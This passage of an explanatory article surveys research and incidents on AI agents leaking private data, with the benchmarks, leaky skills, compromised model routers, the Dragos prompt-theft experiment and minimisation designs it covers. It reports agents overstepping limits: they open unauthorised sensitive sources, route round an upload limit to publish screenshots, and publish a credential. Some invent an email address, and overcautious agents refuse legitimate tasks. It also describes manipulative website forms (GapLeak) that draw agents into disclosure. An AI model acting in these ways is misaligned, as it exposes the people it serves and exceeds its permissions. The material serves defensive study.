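The benchmark's standard is data minimisation, meaning that an agent should use potentially sensitive information only if the task requires it. This differs slightly from judging whether a flow of information fits the norms of its context, though the two standards usually agree. A second language model, GPT-4o, checked every action the agent took and recorded a leak if any of the irrelevant private facts appeared.

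GPT-4o mini leaked in 45.9% of tasks, GPT-4o in 36.2% and GPT-4 Turbo in 25.2%. The rates for two Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were much lower, between 9.8% and 11.8%. However, none of the agents completed half of the tasks, and an agent that gets stuck before it writes anything has little chance to leak. Most of the leaks occurred in long texts. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list.

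The researchers then added worked examples and instructions about private data to the agents' prompts. Leak rates fell to between 6.1% and 17.9%. Task success also fell, by roughly two to six percentage points, mostly because the agents now refused some legitimate requests.

They also asked the models directly whether sharing each private fact would be acceptable. GPT-4o gave the protective answer 91.5% of the time but avoided leaks in only 63.8% of tasks, so it often broke a norm that it could state. The paper concludes that such questions overestimate how well agents protect privacy. Its main results support this for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same on both measures, and both Llama models protected privacy better when doing tasks than when answering questions. The paper's direct comparison doesn't show this because the column for behaviour during tasks repeats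 the task-success figures, apparently by mistake.

### AgentCIBench

Goel and Gurevych tested newer models in June 2026 with AgentCIBench, which covers 15 agents and 117 scenarios. Each scenario fills a simulated workspace of six applications, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list, and gives the agent an everyday request with a particular recipient. It specifies which items the agent's message must include and which it must leave out. The agent completes the task only if it includes every required item, and a single forbidden item counts as a leak. A text-matching program and a language model score the results together, and their scores closely matched those of two human annotators on a tenth of the benchmark.

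The scenarios test three kinds of mistake: including private items that sit next to relevant ones, sending everything in response to a vague request, and sharing content that would suit a different recipient. Because an agent can avoid leaks by refusing tasks, Goel and Gurevych also calculate the leak rate among attempted tasks. This rate is *L* / (1 − *R*), where *L* is the overall leak rate and *R* is the share of tasks refused. For GPT-5.4, it is 18.8% / (1 − 0.419), or 32.4%.

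| Agent | Task completed | Leaked | Refused | Leaked when it attempted the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 52.1% | 60.7% | 6.8% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.0% | 93.2% | 0.9% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

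The average leak rate across all 15 agents was 67.9%, and 12 agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios. The benchmark is deliberately hard because an automated search generated the scenarios and kept those in which trial agents completed the task but disclosed too much. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often agents leak in ordinary use, and Goel and Gurevych recommend using the benchmark to compare agents.

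More capable agents did not reliably leak less. The two that completed the most tasks, both from Google, were among the three that leaked the most. Across all agents, task completion rose weakly with leakage (a correlation of 0.49, just short of statistical significance). The scoring may explain part of this, since an agent that sends everything it can see includes every required item and every forbidden one. Among models from the same developer, Opus leaked far less than the smaller Sonnet, and GPT-5.4 less than its mini version, but Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked slightly more than Gemini 3 Flash. Opus 4.7 shows that an agent can complete most tasks and still leave out forbidden items. How a developer trains a model probably affects leakage more than the model's general ability does.

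Even Opus did worse when it had to operate the applications itself. In the main test, the agents received the contents of the workspace as structured text and wrote one final message. In a follow-up with 50 scenarios, they used the applications by clicking and typing. Opus leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced something to share. Sonnet leaked in 8 of 10, and in one of them it put confidential personnel information about three employees into an update for a colleague. With so few runs, the exact rates are uncertain.

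Instructions helped more than they had in AgentDAM. Goel and Gurevych told three agents to write down, before composing the message, who the recipient was and what that person should receive. The average leak rate among attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, while task completion rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. The agents could evidently often work out what a recipient should receive, but did not do so by default.

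Developers have since replaced several of these models, but the problem has persisted in newer ones. Glow's test used Opus 5, a later model than Opus 4.7. In November 2026, Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reported a test of five models by Cyberhaven, a data security company. Agents with permission to publish outside the company disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated tasks. Cyberhaven and Glow both sell security products, so they have an interest in alarming results. Neither figure measures how often agents leak information in normal work.

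### User error or product bug?

Some of this looks like carelessness by users. Developers gave agents access to their own GitHub accounts, and some let them work unsupervised. Glow notes that most coding agents have a setting that prevents unattended work, and advises companies to have their security teams control it (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*).

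The benchmark scenarios also include requests that a careful user would have worded better. In one, Nora wants a status update, and the user asks the agent to check a to-do list and send her the remaining items. Opus 4.7 sent all 12, including reminders about a plumber, a vet and a dry-cleaner. Goel and Gurevych count this as a serious leak, but the agent roughly followed the request as worded.

All 15 agents received the same requests, yet their leak rates among attempted tasks ranged from 14.0% to 98.3%, so vague requests cannot explain the differences between them. The manufacturer's developer had not worded anything badly either. Asking an agent to check a billing screen does not imply that it should publish a customer's records, and few users would think to forbid that.

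Product bugs cause some leaks. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) describes one that the security company Apiiro found. Claude Code recorded the actions a user had approved in a local settings file, and these records sometimes included secrets. Many of the files ended up in public repositories. Apiiro counted 1,122 secrets there and another 1,160 in related places, such as older versions of files and saved agent conversations. The program around the model stored these secrets, so its developer can correct the code that saves them.

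The screenshot case differs because each piece of software worked as designed. GitHub's tool accepted only text, the private repository kept outsiders out, and the public one was visible to everyone. Because the tool had no upload feature, the agents looked for another way to upload the images and chose one that exposed them. GitHub's update removes that reason to look for another route, but it would not have stopped the assistant with the missing configuration file, which also met an obstacle and used far more access than its task required.

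In both cases, the agent had permissions it did not need for the job. Reviewing a colour change does not require permission to create public repositories, and reviewing code does not require access to every password on the machine. Without those permissions, the agents would have had to find a safer route or tell the developer that they were stuck.

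## Untrustworthy skills, tools and model suppliers

An agent that resists every hostile email and tells the airline only what it needs can still leak Ana's data through the software and services it relies on. Any of these components may be malicious, carelessly built or breached. How much Ana could lose depends mainly on where the component sits in the system.

| Who | What they can see | What they can alter |
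|---|---|---|
| Author of a skill | Files and saved credentials on the machine where the agent runs, if the skill's code runs there | The agent's instructions and actions |
| Author of a remote tool | The data the agent sends to the tool | The tool's results |
| Intermediary between agent and model | The whole context of every request it relays, and the replies | The requests and the replies |
| Company that runs the model | The whole context of every request it receives, and the replies | The replies |

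In Ana's case, the travel company chose who holds these positions.

### Skills that leak credentials

A skill is an installable package of instructions for an agent, usually with scripts that the model can run. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, point out that many agent programs run these scripts directly on the user's computer, where they can access configuration files, saved credentials and the network without separate permission. A skill for comparing fares could therefore open a password file that has nothing to do with flights. A remote tool has less access, since it runs on its author's server and receives only what the agent sends. But its author may hold tokens for many customers, and a thief can steal them all at once, as happened with Salesloft's Drift chat service in 2025.

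To measure how often skills expose credentials, the researchers recorded the contents of the SkillsMP marketplace on 12 February 2026 and drew a random sample of 17,022 from its 170,226 skills. They searched the instructions and code for signs of credential handling, which left 3,156 candidates. Running these in an isolated environment with fake credentials and monitoring their behaviour narrowed the list to 1,427. Finally, three reviewers compared what each skill did with its stated purpose. A credential counted as leaked if it reached any recipient or channel that the skill neither declared nor needed.

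The reviewers confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Of these, 437 were vulnerable through developers' carelessness and 83 were malicious. The sample was a tenth of the marketplace, so the whole marketplace would have contained about 5,200 affected skills, including about 830 malicious ones. The true numbers may be higher, because the researchers set aside 8,343 skills after a keyword search without running them. The researchers found 76.3% of cases only by examining a skill's code and instructions together, so a scanner that reads just one of them would miss most of these leaks.

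Debug logging caused 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in the vulnerable skills (73.5%). Programmers often print values to check that a script is working, and the output usually stays on their own machine. When an agent runs the script, the output becomes part of the tool result and enters the model's context. A printed password therefore reaches the model's supplier, and anyone who can question the agent may be able to retrieve it.

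Another mistake is to write a secret directly into a skill's code, where anyone who downloads the skill can copy it. Chen and colleagues found this in 107 skills. They saw signs of AI-assisted programming in 72% of the cases and concluded that code-generating tools spread this practice. Supporting that conclusion would require a comparison with safe skills, many of which may show the same signs.

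After the researchers reported their findings, all 83 malicious skills disappeared from the marketplace and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with a secret in the code. But developers often distribute skills by forking (making an independent copy of a whole project), and correcting the original does not change the copies. The researchers found secrets in more than 50 forks after they had been removed from the original projects. The service that issued a credential has to cancel it to disable every copy at once. Malicious code spread in a similar way. One piece appeared in 330 files across 70 projects, under 15 different skill names.

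### The shopping skill on ClawHub

Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) describes a scan of all 3,984 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for the agent program OpenClaw. The instructions in 283 skills (7.1%) led the agent to mishandle secrets, for example by passing passwords through the model in readable form. Snyk, which sells security tools, did not class these skills as malware. The 7.1% rate is not directly comparable with the 3.1% on SkillsMP because the marketplaces and criteria differ.

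One of the skills, buy-anything, places orders on Amazon, a job much like the one Ana needs done. The agent asks for the user's card number, expiry date and security code, then writes them into a command that sends them to the payment company Stripe. Stripe returns a token, which the agent uses to place the order. The skill includes a sample conversation in which the user is assured that the Buy Anything service never sees the card details.

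Even if that is true, the details pass through the model's context to the model's supplier and any intermediary, and they stay in the agent's logs. If the user agrees, the agent also saves the full card details in its memory after the first purchase. Snyk warns that injected instructions could later retrieve them. The skill's author seems to have considered only the skill's own service as a possible recipient. Snyk advised users to uninstall the skill but did not report that its author had corrected it.

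### Model routers

A model router, also called a gateway or aggregator, relays requests from agents to several model suppliers through a single address. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists the attractions for developers, including lower costs, simpler key management, a choice of models and a fallback when a supplier fails.

The router can read the conversation despite the encryption, because it is the far end of the encrypted connection. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the router decrypts a request, checks the customer's account, chooses a supplier and attaches its own credential for that supplier. It then sends the request on through a separate encrypted connection, and the reply returns the same way. Between the two connections, the router can read everything, including Ana's instructions, the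 emails her agent has opened, any passwords in them and the model's tool calls.

The router can also change what it relays. If it altered a tool call that pays the airline, Ana's agent would carry out the altered version, because the agent cannot tell whether the router has changed the supplier's reply.

Some routers abuse this position. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) cites a test by Liu and colleagues of 428 routers, of which nine inserted malicious code and 17 accessed the researchers' cloud credentials. Most of the routers tested came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, so the rates of about 2% and 4% are a poor guide to large commercial services.

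A carelessly run router can expose just as much. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the aggregator 302.ai left 17.6 million files open to outsiders, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. The news site Cybernews, which found the files, did not confirm any malicious access.

### Routers in attested hardware

Xie and colleagues propose a router, AEGIS, whose operator cannot read the conversations it relays. It works as follows:

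1. The operator loads the part of the router that handles conversations into an enclave, a protected region of the processor that even the machine's own operating system cannot read.
2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of that exact program and signs it. The signed statement is called an attestation.
3. A small program on the customer's side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the published code.
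4. If they match, it sends the request, encrypted so that only the enclave can open it. The enclave passes the request on to the supplier unchanged.

The operator still handles logins, billing and the choice of supplier account outside the enclave. The code inside the enclave is only 851 lines long, so outsiders can realistically check it. In the researchers' tests, it blocked all four types of router attack they tried and added about six milliseconds to each request.

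Some information remains exposed. The operator learns the length and timing of each request and reply, the number of tokens, which supplier received the request and the credential that the customer uses with the router. The paper's definition of confidentiality allows for this. Suppose that two requests look identical to the operator in all these respects, and that the customer sends one of them, chosen at random. The system is confidential if

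|Pr(the operator guesses which one) − ½| ≤ negl(λ),

where negl(λ) is a quantity that becomes negligible as the security parameter λ, roughly the strength of the encryption, increases. In other words, the operator can do almost no better than toss a coin. It might infer from a sudden large request that Ana's agent had opened an attachment, but it could not read her passport number.

AEGIS protects customers only from the router. It assumes that the model and its supplier are honest, and the supplier still receives the whole conversation in readable form. Attestation proves only which program is running, and that program may still contain mistakes.

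Some suppliers run the model itself in an enclave, and one of them, NEAR AI, had this last problem on 8 November 2026. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran its models, and could then observe requests on one server, including those in confidential mode. An enclave keeps out the machine's owner, but it did not protect these requests because the intruder was running code inside it. The intruder also took account details for about 100 users and the chat histories of 18 older agents that ran outside the enclaves. NEAR AI replaced the affected credentials and fixed the flaw on all its servers.

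The hardware has weaknesses too. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack on Intel and AMD enclaves that requires control of the server and a device connected to its memory. An outside thief would rarely have both, but the company that owns the server could, and enclaves are meant to keep that company out.

### The Dragos experiment

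Researchers at Dragos, an industrial security company, tested whether anyone was reading the prompts that customers send to AI services. Moore (2026) published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. Between July and November 2026, the team sent about two million prompts to widely used services. Each prompt contained canary tokens, which are fake secrets planted so that any use of them reveals a leak. The tokens were web links and credentials, including keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service. Each token was unique, so its use showed which prompt someone had read.

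The experiment revealed thefts from at least three companies that run models, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest began in mid-July. In the largest, an attacker took every request that Dragos sent to one supplier during a few short periods in late October, along with a couple of hundred Amazon keys. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) adds that the supplier had rejected some of these requests before they reached a model. The attacker therefore probably copied traffic as it arrived.

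The thief tested some keys within hours, searched for more credentials and tried to create new ones. One attacker appears to have broken into two of the three suppliers. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied these requests too.

Dragos did not name the suppliers. Two days after its report, Together AI, a company that hosts models, disclosed a theft that may be one of the three. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the company had kept samples of customers' prompts from June and July for testing. One of its own coding agents, which the customers had never used, then put a credential for that private collection in a public GitHub project. An intruder used the credential to download the samples, which included five decoy credentials that security researchers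 had planted. Together AI later reversed the change that had exposed the credential.

Other leaks in the experiment happened without a break-in. On one marketplace, resellers offered models at the lowest prices, switched on request logging and collected the prompts. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One reseller, in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand on the researchers' test servers.

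A customer could also reach these resellers without choosing to. One of the stolen keys had gone to a different router, whose operator was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The operator has since told Dragos that it stopped. The researchers traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems they could not identify.

### Zero retention

Many of these services offer zero data retention, which means the supplier promises not to routinely store prompts and replies after processing a request. In the experiment, this promise failed in two ways.

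*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that in two of the three breaches, the stolen requests included some sent with the zero-retention setting. That setting tells the supplier not to store requests, but an intruder can still copy them as they arrive.

The other failure was at a model supplier. Between July and October, a Chinese AI company's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. They did so for about two-thirds of the requests that specified no data collection or zero retention, so the settings appear to have made no difference. Using an American company that hosted the same models did not help either, because the same system opened the links in those prompts. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos identified the company as MiniMax.

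MiniMax replied on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some requests, stored them in logs and automatically visited some of them. It said it had disabled this on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored addresses. It also said it had found no sign, in the requests it checked, that outsiders had seen prompts or replies.

This explanation is plausible for the automated visits, but a stored address can itself be sensitive. Some links are bearer tokens that let anyone who has them open a private document or reset a password.

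The Hacker News also reports that 24 days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted the prompt's secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, and concluded that the person was reading a saved copy of the full prompt. The person could also have found the link in a log of web addresses, such as the one MiniMax described. In either case, someone had kept part of a customer's request for more than three weeks.

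OpenRouter, a large router that offered access to affected suppliers, responded on 22 November. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company removed three suppliers and notified all customers who might be affected. OpenRouter also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (each endpoint is one supplier's access point for one model). Dragos had flagged some of these, and OpenRouter included others as a precaution. An endpoint must pass validation to regain the status.

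OpenRouter said that the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It is adapting Dragos's method for continuous use and checking whether suppliers forward requests to third parties. By 1 December it had not named the suppliers it removed. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that one of them was apparently Phala, which runs models only in attested hardware.

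### What a user can verify

Canary tokens can show that a supplier leaks data, but they cannot rule out a leak, because they detect only readers who act on what they find. A thief who wants only the conversations, and never tries a key or opens a link, sets off no alarm however many tokens a researcher plants. The three breaches are therefore a minimum, and the suppliers in which Dragos found nothing may also have had intruders who had not used the tokens.

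Attestation lets a customer check which program is running before sending any data. It is still uncommon, although Miller notes that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference, which uses hardware that supports attestation. Customers must still trust the chip maker, and someone competent must have examined the published code.

Skills are easier to inspect because their instructions and code are usually public, and scanners can check them for known problems before anyone installs them. But an inspection covers only the particular copy and version examined. Most users also cannot read code, so they rely on the marketplace.

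Developers mostly have to trust a model supplier's promise about data retention. A developer who uses OpenRouter can restrict requests to zero-retention endpoints, excluding suppliers that may store data. A separate option that excludes suppliers who train models on customers' data is weaker, because it still allows suppliers that store the data without training on it. These settings control where a request goes but do not show whether the supplier honours its policy. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* also points out that the final supplier's policy does not cover a router's own logs.

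It may be hard even to find out which companies are involved. In November 2026, a breach at the model host Fireworks AI exposed some conversations with Notion's AI, as Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*. Someone who had chosen Notion with care might never have heard of Fireworks. Ana is in the same position with the travel company. She can ask which router and model supplier it uses and whether a contract forbids them to keep her data, but she cannot check the answers herself.

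The travel company can also buy access directly from the company that runs the model, which removes the router and any resellers from the chain. Or it can run an open model on its own machines. This would keep Ana's emails off the servers of routers and model suppliers, but a malicious skill on those machines could still read them. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, but Dragos thinks that for most teams, running a model this way makes sense only for the most sensitive work.

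## Data minimisation

Ana cannot check how the travel company's suppliers treat her data, but they can only leak data they receive. Data minimisation is the rule that an organisation collects, uses and shares only the personal data it needs for a purpose. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes this a legal duty. Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary in relation to the purposes" of the processing.

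The word "adequate" sets a lower limit, since an airline that doesn't know a passenger's name cannot issue a valid ticket. The upper limit applies to every field on a form. Legiscope, a data protection compliance site, reports a January 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice under which a rail operator may not make ticket buyers choose a title, "Mr" or "Ms". A form may therefore require data that the service doesn't need, and an agent that fills in every required field may disclose too much.

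Engineers built this rule into software long before AI agents existed. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of agent privacy, describes "Hippocratic databases", which attach a purpose and the person's consent to data and enforce both on every request. According to the survey, such designs suit stored data and single releases, whereas an agent interacts with live data over many steps.

### Data minimisation and least privilege

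Data minimisation limits the data an agent can access, while least privilege limits everything it is able to do. Ana could follow either rule and break the other. If she types in only her travel dates and passport number but hands over a card with no spending limit, the agent has little data but too much power to spend. If she grants read-only access to her whole mailbox, it cannot send or delete anything, but it can read years of correspondence. The two rules overlap when limiting what the agent can read, so removing its access to the mailbox satisfies both.

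### Why "necessary" is hard to fix in advance

Ana's agent may need her phone number, her frequent-flyer number or the time of her last meeting, depending on the airline and the flight, but it learns those only during the task. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* calls this the semantic boundary problem, in which someone has to work out which data a request in ordinary language requires. Until those requirements are known, it is also hard to limit an agent's access without repeatedly interrupting the user.

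In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) apply a strict test, under which an item is necessary only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it. Information that only confirms an answer or adds context fails the test, so Ana's agent needs the dates of the conference but not the rest of the email thread. They recommend that the owner of a workflow, not the agent, set this minimum together with a privacy reviewer or an expert in the field. This is practical for a company that handles the same form repeatedly, but Ana's requests differ each time and she has no privacy reviewer, so a model usually has to infer the minimum from her words.

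### Three points at which to limit data

| Point | A limit in Ana's case | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What the user hands over | Ana types in her dates and passport number and does not connect her mailbox | The airline asks for something she left out |
| What enters the model's context | A filter passes on only the conference emails | The filter misjudges what the task needs |
| What leaves in a form or message | A check deletes the hospital note from the airline's form | The model's supplier has already received the note |

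The AgentDAM benchmark measures leaks at the last of these points. PrivacyPeek measures what enters the agent's context. In one of its 1,182 cases, an agent needs two laboratory results. It can request just those two fields or the patient's whole record, which includes a national identity number and a home address.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten agents with no attacker involved, and all ten took in data they did not need, at rates ranging from 7% to 52% of cases. Agents that completed more tasks tended to take in more unneeded data (rank correlation 0.82). A privacy instruction helped, but it cut the rate by less than half for each of the five agents that received one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 48.2% to 36.5%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and every case was designed to include an opportunity to take too much data, so these rates do not estimate ordinary use.

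### AirGapAgent

Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, proposed an early design for limiting what enters the context. It splits the agent into two models:

1. The user states the task and the outside party involved, such as an airline.
2. A minimiser, which can read all the user's data, selects the items that the task needs. It does this before any contact with the airline and never reads the airline's messages.
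3. A second model deals with the airline and has only the selected items.
4. If the airline asks for anything else, the request goes to the user, who decides.

Let *U* be all the user's data, *t* the task and *d* the user's general instruction about privacy. The minimiser computes

*U*min = *M*d(*t*, *U*).

The airline's question is not an input, so a manipulative question cannot change the selection. At worst, it can extract everything in *U*min.

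The researchers tested this on invented profiles of 20 people, each with 26 fields, in tasks such as booking a restaurant table. The outside party asked for a piece of data either plainly or with a made-up reason for an exception. An ordinary agent running Gemini Ultra, then Google's largest model, protected 94% of the private data from plain questions but only 45% from manipulative ones. With the minimiser, it protected 97% of the data in both cases. However, the share of legitimate plain questions that the agent answered correctly fell from 99% to 89%.

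The separation protects against the airline, but a language model still selects the data, and its judgement depends on how precisely the user describes the task. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave only a broad area, such as "recommendations", protection from plain questions fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. "Help with my trip" would therefore be a poor request for Ana to make. The profiles in the study were also lists of labelled facts. A mailbox is much harder to filter because one email may contain both the conference dates and news of a colleague's illness.

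In AirGapAgent's tests, the minimiser was a large hosted model, so the company running it received the full profile. A later design, *Minim* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), moves the filter to the user's own device. Many agents send everything on the screen to a remote model, including private notifications and login codes. Minim scores each screen element for sensitivity and for how much the current task needs it, then removes sensitive elements that the task does not need before anything leaves the device. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* describes "firewalls" that make outgoing data more abstract and force incoming messages into a fixed structure. With such a firewall, the airline might learn that Ana can fly after 5 p.m. but not that she has an appointment until then.

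### Authorised and reachable sources

The case for minimisation often rests on a short argument:

1. An agent can disclose only data that it has obtained.
2. An agent that receives the minimum for its task obtains nothing more.
3. Therefore, it cannot disclose more than the minimum.

The second premise conflates *authorised sources*, the data a user meant an agent to use, with *reachable sources*, all the data the agent can open. It is true only if every reachable source is also authorised. Suppose Ana writes a summary of her travel details and tells the agent to work from it. If the agent runs in her everyday browser, it can still open her mailbox and airline account. AirGapAgent meets the condition for the model that talks to the airline, because that model cannot open the rest of her data.

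*PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents use a sensitive source when they could avoid it, using 55 tasks and five open-weight models. In one task, the agent needed to know the arrival terminal to book a ride from an airport. It could ask the user, check a public flight page or open the user's travel account, which also held passport and payment details. All three sources gave the same answer.

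On average, the agents opened the confidential source in 30% of the runs in which they completed the task. The rate rose to 45% when the user was unavailable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had seemed the most cautious, at 10%, but reached 42% when the user couldn't answer. Telling a model that the request was urgent made almost no difference.

An instruction to prefer the least intrusive source lowered the average only from 30.0% to 28.9%. Labelling each source by how intrusive it was lowered the average to 22.7%, and combining the labels with the instruction lowered it to about 15%. Biéchy and colleagues had not forbidden the confidential source in the basic test, so the 30% reflects a habit rather than disobedience. The remaining 15% is more worrying, because those agents had been told to prefer the least intrusive source and had the labels to identify it.

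### GapLeak

A website can ask an agent for information the user did not provide, exploiting the difference between the sources the agent is authorised to use and those it can reach. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) demonstrated this.

The adversary runs a website and controls only its form, meaning the fields, the explanatory text beside them and the error messages. It cannot alter the agent's instructions and uses no hidden text or commands that divert the agent from its task. The user gives the agent a set of low-sensitivity sources, *L*, such as a summary document. More sensitive sources, *H*, remain reachable, although the user did not authorise them. An information gap is a requested field *g* such that

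*g* ∉ *L* and *g* ∈ *H*.

When an agent is missing an item, it may search *H* for it, which brings other private material into its context. The form also labels optional details as helpful, and the agent may fill them in from what it has just read. The agent is doing the user's task throughout, so there is no injection to detect.

The researchers built local websites with invented data for four tasks: applying for a job, returning an online purchase, booking travel and filling in a medical intake form. In the travel task, the sensitive sources contained past bookings, payment records, membership numbers, and contact details for relatives and an assistant.

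The tests covered three agent frameworks. BrowserUse is an open-source program that opens its own browser, DoBrowser is a commercial Chrome extension, and Agent-E is an open-source system with separate planning and browsing agents. The six main models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.4 Mini. The only Google model DoBrowser offered was Gemini 3 Flash, and Agent-E ran without GPT 5.4 Mini, which refused the tasks. Each available combination of framework and model ran each task ten times under each condition.

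#### The disclosure score

For each completed task, Cheong and colleagues scored how much of the user's data the agent had submitted without authority. The agent was allowed to fill in required fields, but not to put content from the sensitive sources in optional ones. The score is the mean of breadth, which is the share of sensitive categories disclosed, and severity, which is the same share with each category weighted by its sensitivity.

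Suppose a task has eight categories whose weights add up to 20, and the agent discloses two with a combined weight of 8. Then

breadth = 2/8 = 25%,
severity = 8/20 = 40%,
score = (25% + 40%)/2 = 32.5%.

A separate score measures the share of other people's details disclosed, such as a relative's name or phone number.

With a gap and a manipulative form, the average disclosure score was 36.2% for the user's data and 38.6% for other people's. The paper's headline figure of about 37% combines the two. It measures how much agents disclosed when they completed the task, not how many runs leaked. Scores varied greatly between frameworks. In the travel task, DoBrowser scored 79.2% for the user's data and 96.3% for other people's. Agent-E scored zero for the user's data, but it completed only 10% of those bookings.

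#### What caused the disclosure

Cheong and colleagues call the gap the primary driver. The return task supports this, since Haiku 4.5's score for the user's data rose from zero to 58.1% when the summary lacked a required item. In the travel task, however, several models disclosed more when the summary was complete. Records of their actions suggest that they acted more cautiously when an item was missing, leaving optional fields blank, and added more information, as the form encouraged, when nothing was missing.

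The form's wording therefore matters as well as the gap in the summary, and a complete summary would not necessarily protect Ana. With an honest form and a complete summary, agents completed 83.3% of tasks and disclosed nothing unauthorised.

#### Agents that invented an answer

The missing item in the job application was an email address. Haiku 4.5 and both Gemini 2.5 models, running in BrowserUse, made one up in every run. They disclosed nothing from the sensitive sources, but the false address failed validation and they completed none of the applications.

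Cheong and colleagues suggest that agents guess email addresses because their format is predictable, unlike that of order or insurance numbers. They did not test this explanation. An invented address can also expose the user's data. If Ana's agent made up an address that belonged to someone else, the airline might send that person her itinerary.

#### Instructions to use least privilege

The researchers then tried two sets of written instructions. In the milder set, they advised the agent to avoid unnecessary sensitive sources. In the strict set, they listed the sources it could use and the fields it could submit, and told it to leave all other fields blank. The table covers all frameworks and tasks. Its last column is calculated from the other two as (completed − completed without disclosure) / completed.

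| Condition | Task completed | Completed without unauthorised disclosure | Share of completed tasks with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest form, all materials | 62.0% | 29.7% | 52% |
| Manipulative form, complete summary | 59.1% | 31.1% | 47% |
| Manipulative form, summary with a gap | 41.1% or 52.8% | 10.3% | 75% or 80% |
| Gap, with mild instructions | 38.3% | 20.8% | 46% |
| Gap, with strict instructions | 29.8% | 23.3% | 22% |

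The paper gives two different completion rates for the gap without instructions, so that row lists alternatives. It also states that under strict instructions, task success fell to 30% and disclosure persisted in 77% of completed tasks. The 30% matches the detailed results, but in those results only about 22% of completed tasks involved disclosure. The 77% appears to be the share of all runs that failed, disclosed something or both, since 23.3% of all runs succeeded without disclosure.

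Strict instructions thus worked better than the paper's summary suggests, but they made agents less useful. In the travel task, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 became so cautious that they typed placeholders into required fields, and the form rejected their entries. In the medical task, strict instructions stopped all disclosure to the website, but agents still opened sensitive records, which therefore reached the model's supplier.

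Cheong and colleagues conclude that data minimisation and least privilege are necessary but not sufficient. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it tested least privilege only by asking the agent to follow it. Least privilege in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense would deny the agent permission to open the sensitive sources, which none of the tests did. Such restrictions are difficult in practice because one login often opens both the page an agent needs and many pages it does not.

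### Checks at submission

Cheong and colleagues propose a check just before the agent submits a form. A separate model, GPT-5.5 in their tests, compares each field with the user's summary. It clears any optional field whose content does not follow from the summary and leaves required fields as they are.

In tests on three models in BrowserUse, the check reduced the average score for the user's data from 32.4% to 1.2% and for other people's data from 43.9% to 1.4%. Task success necessarily stayed at 65.0%, because the check never changes a required field.

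The exemption for required fields is also the check's main weakness. GPT 5.4 filled in a required field about professional experience with an employer's name and a job title that were not in the summary, and the check allowed it. Because the website's operator decides which fields are required, the check would also have allowed the agent to give the rail operator the customer's "Mr or Ms". A stricter check could stop and ask the user about any required item missing from the summary, but it would interrupt the user more often.

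A similar check can cover an agent's other actions. Biéchy and colleagues describe *ToolMinimize* (2026) as rewriting the data in a model's tool calls before the calls run. If Ana's agent tried to send her full calendar to a flight-search tool, such a program could reduce the calendar to her travel dates. Like the check on forms, it acts after the data has entered the model's context.

### Privacy preferences for agents

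Filters and checks need some record of what the user allows. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* proposes five groups of preferences:

- whether an agent may be present at all;
- what it may collect;
- how it may reuse and share the data, and whether company staff may read it;
- whether it may stay active after the task;
- which decisions it may make alone.

The default is the minimum that the task needs, and anything beyond it requires the user's explicit choice.

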